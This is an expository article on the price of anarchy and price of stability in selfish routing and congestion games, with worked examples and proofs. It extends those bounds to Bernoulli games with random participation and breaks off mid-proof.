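# Price of Anarchy and Price of Stability in Routing Games with Random Participation and Incomplete Information

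## Selfish routing when demand is known

A routing game models travellers, such as drivers on roads or data packets on the internet, who choose their own routes through a congested network. Each link gets slower as more travellers use it, and each traveller wants the quickest route. Economists have long known that the result wastes time, because travellers do not pay for the delay they cause others. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) traces this explanation back to Dupuit in 1849 and to Pigou and Knight in the 1920s.

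An equilibrium is a state in which no traveller gains by switching routes alone. In 1999 the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring the inefficiency of selfish behaviour by dividing the cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest cost that a central planner could achieve. Papadimitriou later named this ratio the price of anarchy (PoA). The price of stability (PoS) is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

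The classical results assume that everyone knows who will travel. In practice, some people stay at home and others set out unexpectedly, so a newer branch of the theory has each player take part with some probability and works with expected costs. Nearly every definition and proof in that branch modifies one for known demand, and its results are easiest to understand by comparing them with three numbers from the classical theory: 4/3, 5/2 and 1.577.

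### Networks, costs and equilibria

The standard model, as Roughgarden sets it out in *Routing Games* (2007), starts from a set of nodes with one-way links between them. Travellers come in groups, one for each pair of origin and destination, and each group has a fixed amount of traffic. A flow f records how much traffic takes each route. The load f_e on link e is the total traffic on all routes through e, and everyone on that link pays the cost c_e(f_e), usually a travel time. Link costs are never negative, change continuously with load and never fall as load rises. A route costs the sum of its links' costs. Adding up over all travellers gives the social cost,

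C(f) = Σ_e f_e · c_e(f_e),

where the sum runs over all links. A flow that minimises C is optimal.

Most of the exact results concern affine costs, which have the form ax + b with a and b nonnegative and x the load. Here b is the travel time on an empty road and a is the rate at which congestion adds to it. An affine cost with b = 0 is linear. (Many papers write "linear" for both kinds, which matters more than it sounds, because purely linear costs behave quite differently.)

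In a nonatomic game, traffic is a continuous flow and each traveller is negligibly small, so one traveller's change of route does not change any link's cost. The natural equilibrium for such a game goes back to a 1952 paper by Wardrop. A flow is a Wardrop equilibrium if every route in use costs no more than any alternative between the same origin and destination. All routes in use between a given origin and destination therefore cost the same.

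For a single game, the PoA is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the minimum social cost, and the PoS is the social cost of the best equilibrium divided by that minimum. For a class of games, such as all networks with affine costs, each is the supremum of its ratio over the class. A PoA of 1 means that every equilibrium minimizes the social cost.

### Pigou's network

In the smallest example of a loss from selfish routing, one unit of traffic must travel from an origin to a destination over two parallel links. The first link has cost x when its load is x, and the second has cost 1 at any load.

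As long as the first link carries less than the whole unit, its cost is lower than the second link's, so travellers keep moving onto it. In equilibrium all of them use it, each incurs a cost of 1, and the social cost is 1. If a planner sends x units over the first link and 1 − x over the second, the social cost is x² + (1 − x), which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The ratio of the equilibrium cost to this minimum is 4/3. Nobody would be worse off under the planner's split than in equilibrium, because half the travellers would still incur a cost of 1 and the other half would incur 1/2.

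Selfish routing is inefficient because travellers ignore the delay they cause others. If a link has load x and cost c(x), a little extra traffic raises the social cost at the rate c(x) + x·c′(x), called the marginal cost. The first term is the newcomer's own cost, and the second is the added delay to everyone already on the link. On Pigou's first link the marginal cost is 2x, so at full load each traveller adds 2 to the social cost, compared with 1 on the other link. When x·c(x) is convex, the optimal flow is the Wardrop equilibrium that would arise if each traveller's cost were the marginal cost.

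Selfish routing causes no loss when costs are purely linear. The marginal cost of ax is 2ax, twice the actual cost on every link, and doubling all costs leaves the ranking of routes unchanged. The equilibrium is therefore also optimal. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) traces this result to earlier work by Dafermos and Sparrow. With affine costs, waste occurs only when the network has both congestion-dependent and fixed costs.

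The same ratio arises in Braess's paradox. Two routes lead from s to t, one through v and one through w. Links s→v and w→t have cost x, where x is the traffic on the link, and links v→t and s→w have cost 1. At equilibrium, one unit of traffic splits evenly between the routes, and each traveler's cost is 3/2. If a link of cost 0 is added from v to w, the route s→v→w→t is never worse than the other two, so all traffic moves to it and each traveler's cost rises to 2. The optimal cost is still 3/2, so the ratio is 2/(3/2) = 4/3.

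### Why 4/3 is the worst case

The two examples agree because of a general bound. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that in every nonatomic game with affine costs, on any network and with any number of origins and destinations, the equilibrium costs at most 4/3 times the optimum.

The shortest proof rests on a variational inequality, a way of characterising an equilibrium by comparing it with every other flow at fixed prices. Let f be an equilibrium and freeze each link's cost at its equilibrium value c_e(f_e). At these frozen prices every traveller already uses a cheapest route. Any other flow g that carries the same traffic must therefore cost at least as much at the same prices:

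Σ_e f_e · c_e(f_e) ≤ Σ_e g_e · c_e(f_e).

The left side is C(f). Take g to be optimal, and split each term on the right into what g really costs and a correction:

g_e · c_e(f_e) = g_e · c_e(g_e) + g_e · [c_e(f_e) − c_e(g_e)].

If g_e is at least f_e, the correction is zero or negative and can go. Otherwise, for a cost ax + b, it equals a·g_e(f_e − g_e). The product g_e(f_e − g_e) is largest when g_e is half of f_e, so the correction is at most a·f_e²/4, which is at most a quarter of f_e · c_e(f_e). Summing over links gives

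C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f)/4,

and hence C(f) ≤ (4/3)·C(g). Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, draw this as a picture: the correction is the area of a rectangle wedged between the vertical axis and the cost line, and such a rectangle never fills more than a quarter of the large rectangle with sides f_e and c_e(f_e). In Pigou's network nothing is lost at any step, since the congested link has b = 0 and the optimal load is exactly half the equilibrium load.

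Roughgarden and Tardos had given a different proof, which shows directly that the planner cannot reduce the total cost below 3/4 of the equilibrium cost C(f). With affine costs, half the equilibrium flow, f/2, is optimal for half the traffic and costs at least C(f)/4. The marginal costs at f/2 equal the ordinary costs at f, so sending the other half of the traffic adds at least C(f)/2, whichever routes the planner chooses. The total is therefore at least 3/4 of C(f). This argument depends on the affine form, because with quadratic costs no fixed fraction of the equilibrium flow is in general optimal for the same fraction of the traffic.

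The variational inequality also implies that, with affine costs, selfish routing costs no more than the best routing of 5/4 times as much traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos had earlier proved the corresponding result with twice as much traffic for any continuous nondecreasing costs, including costs so steep that the PoA has no finite bound.

### Steeper costs, and why topology does not matter

Replacing the cost x in Pigou's network with the steeper cost x^d leaves the equilibrium cost at 1. The optimal cost, however, falls towards 0 as d grows, because a planner can send a small fraction of the traffic over the constant link and bring the cost of the other link close to 0.

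Pigou's construction works with any cost function c. Give one link the cost c and the other the constant cost c(r), and send r units across. If all of them take the first link, that is an equilibrium, and it costs r·c(r). A planner who leaves only x units there pays x·c(x) + (r − x)·c(r). The worst ratio obtainable in this way from a class of cost functions is the Pigou bound of the class:

α = sup r·c(r) / [x·c(x) + (r − x)·c(r)],

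where the supremum runs over all c in the class and all x, r ≥ 0 (with 0/0 counted as 1). For affine costs α is 4/3. For polynomials with nonnegative coefficients it is 1.626 at degree 2, 1.896 at degree 3 and 2.151 at degree 4. At degree d it is 1/[1 − d·(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d)], which grows roughly like d/ln d.

By construction α is a lower bound on the PoA whenever the class contains the constant functions. It is also an upper bound on every network. Set r = f_e and x = g_e on each link, and the definition of α rearranges to

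g_e · c_e(g_e) ≥ f_e · c_e(f_e)/α + (g_e − f_e) · c_e(f_e).

Summed over links, the last term is nonnegative, because that is precisely the variational inequality. What remains is C(g) ≥ C(f)/α.

The proof uses the shape of the network only through the variational inequality, which holds in every network. The rest of the proof treats each link separately. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, concluded that if constant costs are available, two parallel links already give the worst ratio that any network can reach. Without constant costs, the worst case may need many parallel links, or many disjoint paths, that together approximate a constant cost. Some condition of this sort is necessary. For purely linear costs ax, α is still 4/3, but the true PoA is 1 because no combination of such links can approximate a fixed cost.

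Real traffic seems to stay well below these upper bounds. Transport planners commonly model congestion with polynomials of degree 4, for which the bound is 2.151. Correa and colleagues cite computations on several realistic road networks in which the largest ratio was 1.15. They explain that driving time on an empty road is a substantial part of driving time at rush hour. If every link's empty-road cost is at least a fraction η of its equilibrium cost, the bound falls from α to 1/(1 − (1 − η)β), where β = 1 − 1/α. In Los Angeles, then the most congested city in the United States, a trip took 1.75 times as long at rush hour as on empty roads. If that ratio held on every link, η would be about 0.57 and the bound for degree 4 would be about 1.3.

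### Finitely many players

An atomic game has finitely many players, and each adds one unit of load to every link on their route. If n_e players use link e, each of them pays c_e(n_e) there, and the social cost is Σ_e n_e · c_e(n_e), as before. The equilibrium is now a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses one route and no player can lower their own cost by switching alone. If players instead have different sizes, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and the worst ratio for affine costs rises to (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618.

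The definition resembles Wardrop's, but a player considering a new link e must account for the congestion they would add. If n_e players already use the link, its cost to the new player is c_e(n_e + 1) rather than c_e(n_e). Alternatives therefore look slightly worse than they would to a traveller with a negligible effect on congestion, so inefficient arrangements can persist.

A two-player version of Pigou's network has equilibria with different total costs. One link has cost x, where x is the number of players using it, and the other has a fixed cost of 2. If both players take the first link, each has a cost of 2 and would have the same cost on the other link, so this is an equilibrium with a total cost of 4. If the players take different links, their costs are 1 and 2. This is also an equilibrium, because the player on the fixed-cost link would still have a cost of 2 after switching. Its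 total cost of 3 is optimal, so the game has a PoA of 4/3 and a PoS of 1.

The gap can be larger in more complicated networks. Roughgarden describes an example due to Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, on a triangle with corners u, v and w. The links u→v, u→w, v→w and w→v each have cost x, where x is the number of players using the link, and the links v→u and w→u have cost 0. Four players want to travel from u to v, from u to w, from v to w and from w to v. Each can go directly or through the third corner. If all go directly, each has cost 1 and the total is 4, which is optimal. If all take the detour, u→v and u→w carry two players each, while v→w and w→v carry one each. The two players who start at u then have cost 3 each and the other two have cost 2 each, for a total of 10. No player can gain by switching to the direct link. The player from u to v would be the third on that link and still have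 cost 3, the player from v to w would be the second on theirs and still have cost 2, and the other two cases are symmetric. The detours are therefore an equilibrium, and the ratio of its total cost to the optimum is 10/4 = 5/2.

Here the shape of the network does affect the PoA. In *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing*, Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2010) cite a result that the PoA for affine costs is 4/3 on parallel links open to every player, the same value as in the two-player example. They also proved that it rises back to 5/2 if each player may use only some of the links.

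### Rosenthal's potential

That pure equilibria exist at all in these games follows from an argument that Robert Rosenthal published in 1973. Rosenthal's games, called congestion games, are slightly more general than routing games, in that a strategy may be any set of resources and need not form a path. For a profile s (a list of one strategy per player) define

Φ(s) = Σ_e [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(n_e)].

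When one player switches routes, Φ increases by c_e(n_e + 1) for each link the player joins and decreases by c_e(n_e) for each link the player leaves. The player's own cost changes by exactly the same amount, so Φ is a potential function. There are finitely many profiles, so one of them minimises Φ, and in that profile no player can gain by switching.

Nonatomic games have a potential too, with the integral of c_e from 0 to f_e in place of the sum. This potential is a convex function on a convex set of flows, which is why PoA and PoS coincide in nonatomic games but not in atomic ones. The Wardrop equilibria are exactly its minimisers. The function is flat between any two minimisers, so every link has the same cost in both. All Wardrop equilibria of a game therefore have the same social cost.

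With whole players, flow cannot shift gradually from one profile to another. A profile can be an equilibrium because no single switch lowers Φ, even though several switches together would. In the triangle, the detour profile has Φ = 8 and the direct profile has Φ = 4, but if only one player switches from the detour to the direct route, Φ stays at 8. In the two-player example, both equilibria have a potential of 3 but different social costs.

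### Smoothness and the bound of 5/2

The upper bound on the PoA of atomic games has a proof of a general type, which Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, isolated and called a smoothness argument. Write C_i(s) for the cost of player i in profile s, and (t_i, s_−i) for the profile in which player i alone switches from s to the strategy that i has in another profile t. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two profiles s and t,

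Σ_i C_i(t_i, s_−i) ≤ λ·C(t) + μ·C(s).

On the left each player in turn makes a solitary switch, starting from s each time, and the inequality limits the sum of what they would then pay. Suppose that λ > 0 and μ < 1, and let s be an equilibrium and t an optimal profile. Then:

C(s) = Σ_i C_i(s), by the definition of social cost;

Σ_i C_i(s) ≤ Σ_i C_i(t_i, s_−i), because no player gains by switching alone;

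Σ_i C_i(t_i, s_−i) ≤ λ·C(t) + μ·C(s), by smoothness.

Collecting the terms in C(s) gives C(s) ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)]·C(t), so the PoA is at most λ/(1 − μ).

For affine costs, let n_e be the number of players on link e in s and m_e the number in t. A player who switches to t_i finds at most n_e + 1 players on each link of the new route, the player included, and link e lies on m_e of these new routes. The left side of the smoothness condition is therefore at most

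Σ_e m_e · [a_e(n_e + 1) + b_e].

It remains to separate m from n. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, did this with an inequality for nonnegative whole numbers:

m(n + 1) ≤ (5/3)·m² + (1/3)·n².

We can check the inequality by multiplying by 3 and moving everything to one side, which gives 5m² + n² − 3m(n + 1) ≥ 0. For m = 0 the left side is n². For m = 1 it is (n − 1)(n − 2), which is never negative for whole n. For m ≥ 2 it is a quadratic in n with no real roots, so it is always positive. Applied to each link, the inequality shows that every atomic game with affine costs is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the PoA is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

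The inequality can fail when m and n are not whole numbers. At m = 1 and n = 1.5, for example, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is about 2.42. Equality holds at m = 1 with n = 1 or n = 2. The triangle example meets the bound exactly because it has these loads, since each congestible link carries one player in the optimum and one or two in the bad equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found other examples that meet the bound for any number of players that is three or more; with two players the worst ratio is 2. If all players have the same set of strategies, the worst ratio for N players is slightly lower, (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which tends to 5/2 as N grows.

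The proof of the 4/3 bound for continuous traffic has the same form, with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, but without the "+ 1". That term is the deviating player's own contribution to the load, which is negligible when traffic is continuous.

A smoothness argument uses the equilibrium condition only once, in the second of the three lines. The smoothness inequality must hold for all profiles, so it can be averaged over random profiles. Roughgarden showed that any bound obtained in this way also holds, unchanged, for equilibria in which players randomise, for correlated equilibria (in which a mediator draws a profile at random and privately recommends a strategy to each player), and for the long-run average of play by people who learn from experience, even if their play never converges. Roughgarden also proved that, for congestion games with any class of cost functions, the best choice of λ and μ gives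 the exact worst-case PoA. The same averaging makes smoothness a natural tool when participation is random.

### The price of stability: 1.577

The best equilibrium is hard to describe directly, and a bound on all equilibria does not determine how good it is. Rosenthal's potential Φ helps because there is always an equilibrium that minimises Φ, and its potential is at most that of the optimum.

With affine costs, this gives a first bound on the PoS. A link with n players contributes an² + bn to the social cost C and an(n + 1)/2 + bn to the potential Φ, so Φ lies between C/2 and C. If s minimises Φ and t is optimal, then C(s) ≤ 2Φ(s) ≤ 2Φ(t) ≤ 2C(t), so the PoS is at most 2.

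Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, improved this to 1.6 by using the equilibrium condition as well. Caragiannis and colleagues then found the best way to combine the two facts. Twice the inequality Φ(s) ≤ Φ(t), rearranged, is

C(s) ≤ Σ_e [a_e(m_e² + m_e − n_e) + b_e(2m_e − n_e)],

and the equilibrium condition, summed over players, is

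C(s) ≤ Σ_e [a_e·m_e(n_e + 1) + b_e·m_e].

Give the first inequality the weight γ = 2√3 − 3 ≈ 0.464 and the second the weight 1 − γ, and add them. A further inequality for whole numbers, similar in kind to the one behind 5/2, then bounds the sum by

C(s) ≤ [(1 − γ)/2]²·C(s) + (1 + γ)·C(t).

Numerically, C(s) is at most 0.072·C(s) + 1.464·C(t), and so C(s)/C(t) is at most 1 + 1/√3 ≈ 1.577.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had already constructed games that approach this value. A high PoS requires a game in which even the best equilibrium is bad, which rules out the triangle, whose best equilibrium is optimal. In their construction, each of N players has a selfish strategy and a cooperative one. Some resources belong to a single player's cooperative strategy. Others link one player's selfish strategy with another's cooperative strategy. The rest correspond to groups of k players, with one resource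 for each group, which members use when they cooperate and outsiders use when they are selfish. The construction sets the coefficients of the linear costs so that a player's two strategies cost the same, whatever the others do. A small extra cost on the cooperative strategies then makes the selfish one strictly better, so the game has only one equilibrium, in which everyone is selfish. With k at about 21% of N, the cost of that equilibrium approaches 1 + 1/√3 times the optimum as N grows.

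## How the two ratios are defined when participation is random

The bounds of 5/2 and 1.577 hold for atomic games in which every player is certain to travel. The simplest way to relax this assumption is to keep the list of players fixed but make their participation random. In *Congestion Games with Agent Failures*, Meir and colleagues (2012) studied games in which any player may fail to take part and one player's failure may depend on another's. In *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019) assumed that players drop out independently, which allowed them to compute both ratios exactly. They called the model a Bernoulli congestion game because each player's participation is a Bernoulli random variable, which equals 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise.

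### The Bernoulli congestion game

In an atomic game with players 1 to n, each player i has a participation probability p_i. Every player first chooses a route, knowing the network, the list of players and all the probabilities, but not who will travel. Each player i then becomes active with probability p_i, independently of the others. Active players travel on their chosen routes and incur the resulting costs, while inactive players incur no cost and add no load. Players do not change routes after seeing the traffic.

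Participation can be modelled as independent even if rain may keep many drivers at home at once. Rainy and dry mornings can be treated as two separate games with different probabilities, and independence then has to hold only within each. The model can also include people who decide for themselves whether to travel, if "stay at home" is one of their routes. Replacing the zero cost of inactivity with another constant would leave the equilibria unchanged. A positive constant would add the same amount to the equilibrium cost and the optimal cost, which pulls their ratio towards 1, so zero is the right choice for studying the worst case.

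For a profile s, let N_e(s) be the number of active players whose route includes link e. This load is now random. Let N_e^(−i)(s) be the same count without player i. The expected cost of player i is

C_i(s) = p_i · Σ_e E[c_e(1 + N_e^(−i)(s))],

where the sum runs over the links of i's route and E denotes an expected value. The factor p_i is the probability that player i pays anything at all. The 1 inside the cost is player i, who is certainly on the road whenever there is a bill to pay. Because of independence, i's own presence carries no news about the others, so their load has the same distribution whether or not i travels.

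The 1, which counts the player's own load, matters a good deal when travel is unlikely. Suppose ten players have chosen a link and each is active with probability 0.1. The link carries one player on average, but a player who is on it expects a load of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9.

A profile is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no player i can lower C_i by choosing a different route. Since p_i multiplies the cost of every route equally, players rank their routes the same way before and after learning that they will travel.

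Adding up over players gives the expected social cost,

C(s) = Σ_i C_i(s) = Σ_e E[N_e(s) · c_e(N_e(s))].

With an affine cost ax + b, a link contributes a·E[N²] + b·E[N] to this sum. The expected square of a random number is the square of its mean plus its variance, so fluctuations in load raise the expected social cost even when the average load stays the same. A link with cost x that always carries five players has a social cost of 25. If ten players choose the link and each is active with probability 1/2, the average load is still five, but the variance is 2.5 and the expected social cost is 27.5.

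### Ratios of expected costs

An equilibrium is compared with the profile s* that has the lowest expected social cost. This is the profile an ordinary planner would choose, assigning a route to every player before learning which of them will travel. Cominetti and colleagues chose this benchmark so that the planner faces the same uncertainty as the players. The alternative is a prophet planner, who sees who is travelling before assigning routes. Both planners appear in the title of the journal version of their work, *Ordinary and Prophet Planning Under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games*.

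For a single game, the definitions are then

PoA = max C(s)/C(s*) and PoS = min C(s)/C(s*),

where s ranges over the Bayesian Nash equilibria. For the class of all games with affine costs and participation probability p, PoA(p) and PoS(p) are the suprema of these two ratios. At p = 1 they are the familiar 5/2 and 1.577.

Both definitions divide one expected cost by another. One could instead compute a ratio for each possible outcome and average the ratios, and some earlier work did so. Mavronicolas, Panagopoulou and Spirakis, in *Cost Sharing Mechanisms for Fair Pricing of Resource Usage*, let the players' demands be random, took the expected value of the ratio at the worst equilibrium, and then took the worst case over a class of probability distributions. They named the result the diffuse price of anarchy. Hoefer and Souza (2007), in *Tradeoffs and Average-Case Equilibria in Selfish Routing*,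 used the expected ratio for a single distribution. Their players send messages of random length over parallel links, and the expected price of anarchy is

E[max cost(S)/cost(S*)],

where S ranges over the equilibria for the lengths that actually occur and S* is the best assignment for those lengths.

The expected ratio can be well above or well below the ratio of expected costs. Suppose half of all days are quiet, with an optimal cost of 1, and half are busy, with an optimal cost of 100. If the equilibrium cost is 2 on quiet days and 100 on busy days, the expected ratio is 1.5, but the ratio of expected costs is 102/101, or about 1.01. If the equilibrium cost is instead 1 on quiet days and 200 on busy days, the expected ratio is still 1.5, but the ratio of expected costs is 201/101, or about 1.99. The expected ratio gives every day the same weight, however few people travel, while the ratio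 of expected costs weights each day by its optimal total travel time, which seems better for measuring how many hours selfish routing wastes over a year.

Hoefer and Souza's definition also changes what the players know. Its equilibrium condition depends on the realised message lengths, so each outcome has its own set of equilibria. In a Bernoulli game, the players commit to a single profile that applies to every outcome.

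The two-player version of Pigou's network, with costs x and 2, shows how much this can matter. Let each player be active with probability 1/2. Suppose the ratio is computed for each outcome and then averaged. It exceeds 1 only when both players travel, which happens with probability 1/4. The worst equilibrium then costs 4 and the optimum costs 3. If the ratio counts as 1 when nobody travels, its expected value is (1/4)(4/3) + 3/4 = 13/12. In the Bernoulli game, a player who joins the other on the first link has an expected cost of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 when active, which is less than 2, so both choose that link. Their expected social cost is (1/4)·4 + (1/2)·1 = 1.5. Using different links also gives (1/2)·1 + (1/2)·2 = 1.5, so the equilibrium is optimal and the PoA is 1.

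### A pure equilibrium always exists

Both definitions rely on the existence of an equilibrium, and every Bernoulli game has one. To prove this, we can extend Rosenthal's argument by averaging his potential over all possible sets of participants.

Fix a set I of active players. It occurs with probability

p(I) = Π_{i in I} p_i · Π_{i not in I} (1 − p_i).

Given I, the players in it are playing an ordinary atomic game. Write Φ_I for its Rosenthal potential, and suppose that player i switches routes. If i belongs to I, then i's cost and Φ_I change by the same amount. If i does not belong to I, neither of them changes, because i pays nothing and adds no load. The two changes are therefore equal for every set I. Multiply them by p(I) and add over all sets. The changes in i's cost add up to the change in C_i, and the changes in Φ_I add up to the change in

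Φ(s) = Σ_I p(I) · Φ_I(s) = E[Σ_e Σ_{k=1}^{N_e(s)} c_e(k)].

So Φ is a potential function for the Bernoulli game, and any profile that minimises it is a pure Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

The proof does not depend on the shape of the cost functions, and it does not require independence, since it holds for any probabilities p(I) that sum to 1. *Bayesian Ignorance* (Alon, Emek and colleagues, 2010) states the general result that if chance selects one of several games, each with a potential, then the average of the potentials is a potential for the game the players face beforehand. Meir and colleagues also proved that their games with failures always have a pure equilibrium, although in their formulation these games are not always congestion games.

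A player who travels half the time is different from a player half the size who always travels. A pure equilibrium always exists when players differ only in their probabilities of travelling, but may not exist when they differ in size.

### Equal probabilities give a deterministic game

If all players have the same probability p, the random game is a deterministic one in disguise. Suppose that x players have chosen a link. From the point of view of any one of them, the number X of active players among the other x − 1 has a binomial distribution, whoever those others are. The expected cost of the link to that player therefore depends only on x:

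c^p(x) = p · E[c(1 + X)].

This is an ordinary cost function in which x counts everyone who has chosen the link, active or not. Replacing each c with c^p gives an atomic game with known demand that has the same equilibria and expected costs as the Bernoulli game, and hence the same PoA and PoS. This replacement doesn't work with unequal probabilities, because the expected cost of a link then depends on which players have chosen it as well as how many. That hardly matters for bounding the PoA, since Cominetti and colleagues proved that the worst-case PoA with unequal probabilities is never higher than if every player had the largest of them.

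For an affine cost the calculation takes one line. The mean of X is (x − 1)p, so

c^p(x) = p[a(1 + (x − 1)p) + b] = p[a(1 − p + px) + b].

Affine costs are tractable largely because the expected cost depends only on the mean of X. With c(x) = x², the expected cost would also include the variance of X, so the cost at the average load would understate the expected cost to travellers.

The new cost is also affine, with slope ap² and constant term ap(1 − p) + pb. A purely linear cost (b = 0) therefore gains a positive constant whenever 0 < p < 1, because the expected load from other travellers shrinks in proportion to p while a traveller's own unit of load does not. At p = 1/2 this constant equals the new slope, and at p = 0.1 it is nine times the new slope.

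Selfish routing is harmless in continuous traffic with linear costs because the marginal cost is exactly twice the actual cost on every link. This relation fails in the Bernoulli game. An active player on a link with cost ax and x − 1 other users has an expected cost of a[1 + p(x − 1)] and adds ap(x − 1) to the expected costs of the others. The sum of these is about the same as the player's own cost if p(x − 1) is close to 0, and about twice as much if p(x − 1) is large. Players therefore underestimate the social cost of a crowded link by more than that of a nearly empty one, and they may choose the crowded link when the planner would not.

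For all nonnegative a and b, the constant in c^p is at least (1 − p)/p times the slope. Conversely, every affine cost that meets this condition equals c^p for some nonnegative a and b. Bernoulli games with affine costs and common probability p are therefore equivalent to ordinary atomic games whose affine costs meet the condition. The bound of 5/2 holds for all affine costs, so it applies to these games too. As p falls, the condition becomes stricter and the class of games shrinks, so neither PoA(p) nor PoS(p) can rise. Cominetti and colleagues proved that, for every family of cost functions, the PoA cannot rise as p falls.

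The PoS of a single game, however, can jump as p changes. In the two-player Pigou network at p = 1, the optimal outcome puts the players on different links. It is an equilibrium only because the player on the constant link would have the same cost, 2, on either link. If p is even slightly below 1, that player switches, because the expected cost on the other link is 1 + p, which is less than 2. The only equilibrium then has both players on the first link, with an expected social cost of 2p(1 + p), compared with 3p for the split. The PoS of this game is therefore close to 4/3 for p just below 1, but exactly 1 at p = 1.

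Uncertainty can also remove a bad equilibrium. *Atomic Congestion Games with Stochastic Demand* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two players who start from different origins and share a destination. Each origin has a direct link to the destination with cost x, and a player can also cross to the other origin at a cost of 1 and take the direct link from there. An active player's cost is 1 if both go direct and 2 if both cross over. If both cross over and one then switches back to their own direct link, that player meets the other there with probability p and has an expected cost of 1 + p. At p = 1 this is another tie, so crossing over is an equilibrium and the PoA is 2, the worst possible with two players. For any smaller p, switching back lowers the player's expected cost, so both players go direct and the PoA drops to 1. Meir and colleagues proved that new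 equilibria never emerge in the limit as failure probabilities approach 0, which fits both examples.

### Pigou's network with random travellers

Cominetti and colleagues also used a larger Pigou network, where ties do not matter. The 2k players all have the same origin, destination and participation probability p > 0. The upper link has cost x, and the lower link has constant cost 1 + 2kp.

Even if everyone chooses the upper link, an active player there expects a load of 1 + (2k − 1)p, which is slightly less than the cost of the lower link. The upper link is therefore strictly better for every player, whatever the others do, and the only equilibrium has all 2k players on it. Each of them is active with probability p, so its expected social cost is

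2kp · [1 + (2k − 1)p].

Suppose that the planner assigns j players to the upper link and the rest to the lower one. The expected social cost is then

jp · [1 + (j − 1)p] + (2k − j)p · (1 + 2kp).

As a function of j this is a parabola with its lowest point at j = k + 1/2, so the best whole numbers are k and k + 1, which cost the same. Taking j = k, an even split, gives kp · [2 + (3k − 1)p]. Because there is only one equilibrium, PoA and PoS coincide:

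PoA = PoS = (4kp + 2 − 2p)/(3kp + 2 − p).

With k = 10 and p = 0.1, for instance, there are 20 players, of whom two travel on average, and the lower link has a cost of 3. In equilibrium, an active player has an expected cost of 2.9, so the expected social cost is 20 × 0.1 × 2.9 = 5.8. Under the even split, an active player's expected cost is 1.9 on the upper link and 3 on the lower one, and the expected social cost is 1.9 + 3 = 4.9. The ratio of the two social costs is about 1.18. In equilibrium, each active player also adds 1.9 to the expected costs of the others, so a trip on the upper link adds 4.8 to the expected social cost, compared with 3 for a trip on the lower link.

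The ratio depends mostly on how many people are likely to travel:

| Participation probability | 20 players (k = 10) | 200 players (k = 100) | 2,000 players (k = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| p = 0.1 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| p = 1 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

When 2k players each travel with a small probability p, the ratio is close to (4kp + 2)/(3kp + 2), which depends only on the expected number of travellers, 2kp. For example, 200 players with p = 0.01 and 20 players with p = 0.1 have nearly equal ratios, because both cases average two travellers.

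For any fixed p > 0, the ratio tends to 4/3 as k grows, because each player's own unit of load becomes negligible beside the load from everyone else and the game comes to resemble Pigou's original network with continuous traffic. If k is fixed and p tends to 0, the ratio tends to 1, because travellers almost never meet and so almost never delay each other. But PoA(p) and PoS(p) are suprema over games with any number of players, so both are at least 4/3 for every p > 0.

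## The upper bound on the price of anarchy for each participation probability

With affine costs, PoA(p) lies between 4/3 and 5/2 for every p > 0. Cominetti, Scarsini, Schröder and Stier-Moses found its exact value. Their theorem, in *Ordinary and Prophet Planning Under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games*, has three parts:

PoA(p) = 4/3 for 0 < p ≤ 1/4;

PoA(p) = [1 + p + √(p(2 + p))] / [1 − p + √(p(2 + p))] for 1/4 ≤ p ≤ p₁;

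PoA(p) = 1 + p + p²/(1 + p) for p₁ ≤ p ≤ 1.

Here p₁ ≈ 0.3774 is the only real root of 8p³ + 4p² = 1. Neighbouring formulas agree at their shared endpoints, so the ratio is continuous, but its graph has kinks at 1/4 and p₁. The table lists some values of the ratio and the smoothness parameters λ and μ that give each value as λ/(1 − μ).

| Participation probability p | PoA(p) | λ | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
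| 0.1 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| 0.35 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 0.22 |
| 0.3774 | 1.48 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 2.07 | 1.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 0.33 |

Even a small chance of absence lowers the price of anarchy, the largest possible ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost. The ratio is 2.5 when every player always travels, at most 2.33 when each stays at home one day in ten, and 1.67 when each travels half the time. At p = 1/4 it falls to 4/3, the value for continuous traffic, and it stays there for all smaller p. This is surprising because the bound also covers games with only three or four players, each of whom adds noticeably to congestion.

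### One inequality for every link

The proof is a smoothness argument for the deterministic game with costs c^p. For two profiles s and t and a single link, let m be the number of players who choose the link in s and k the number who choose it in t, whether or not they travel.

As in the proof of the 5/2 bound, where these numbers were n and m, the game is (λ, μ)-smooth if every link satisfies

k · c^p(m + 1) ≤ λ · k · c^p(k) + μ · m · c^p(m)

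for all whole numbers k and m, including 0. For the cost x, the expected cost c^p(x) is p(1 − p + px). Dividing by p gives the load inequality

k(1 + pm) ≤ λk(1 − p + pk) + μm(1 − p + pm).

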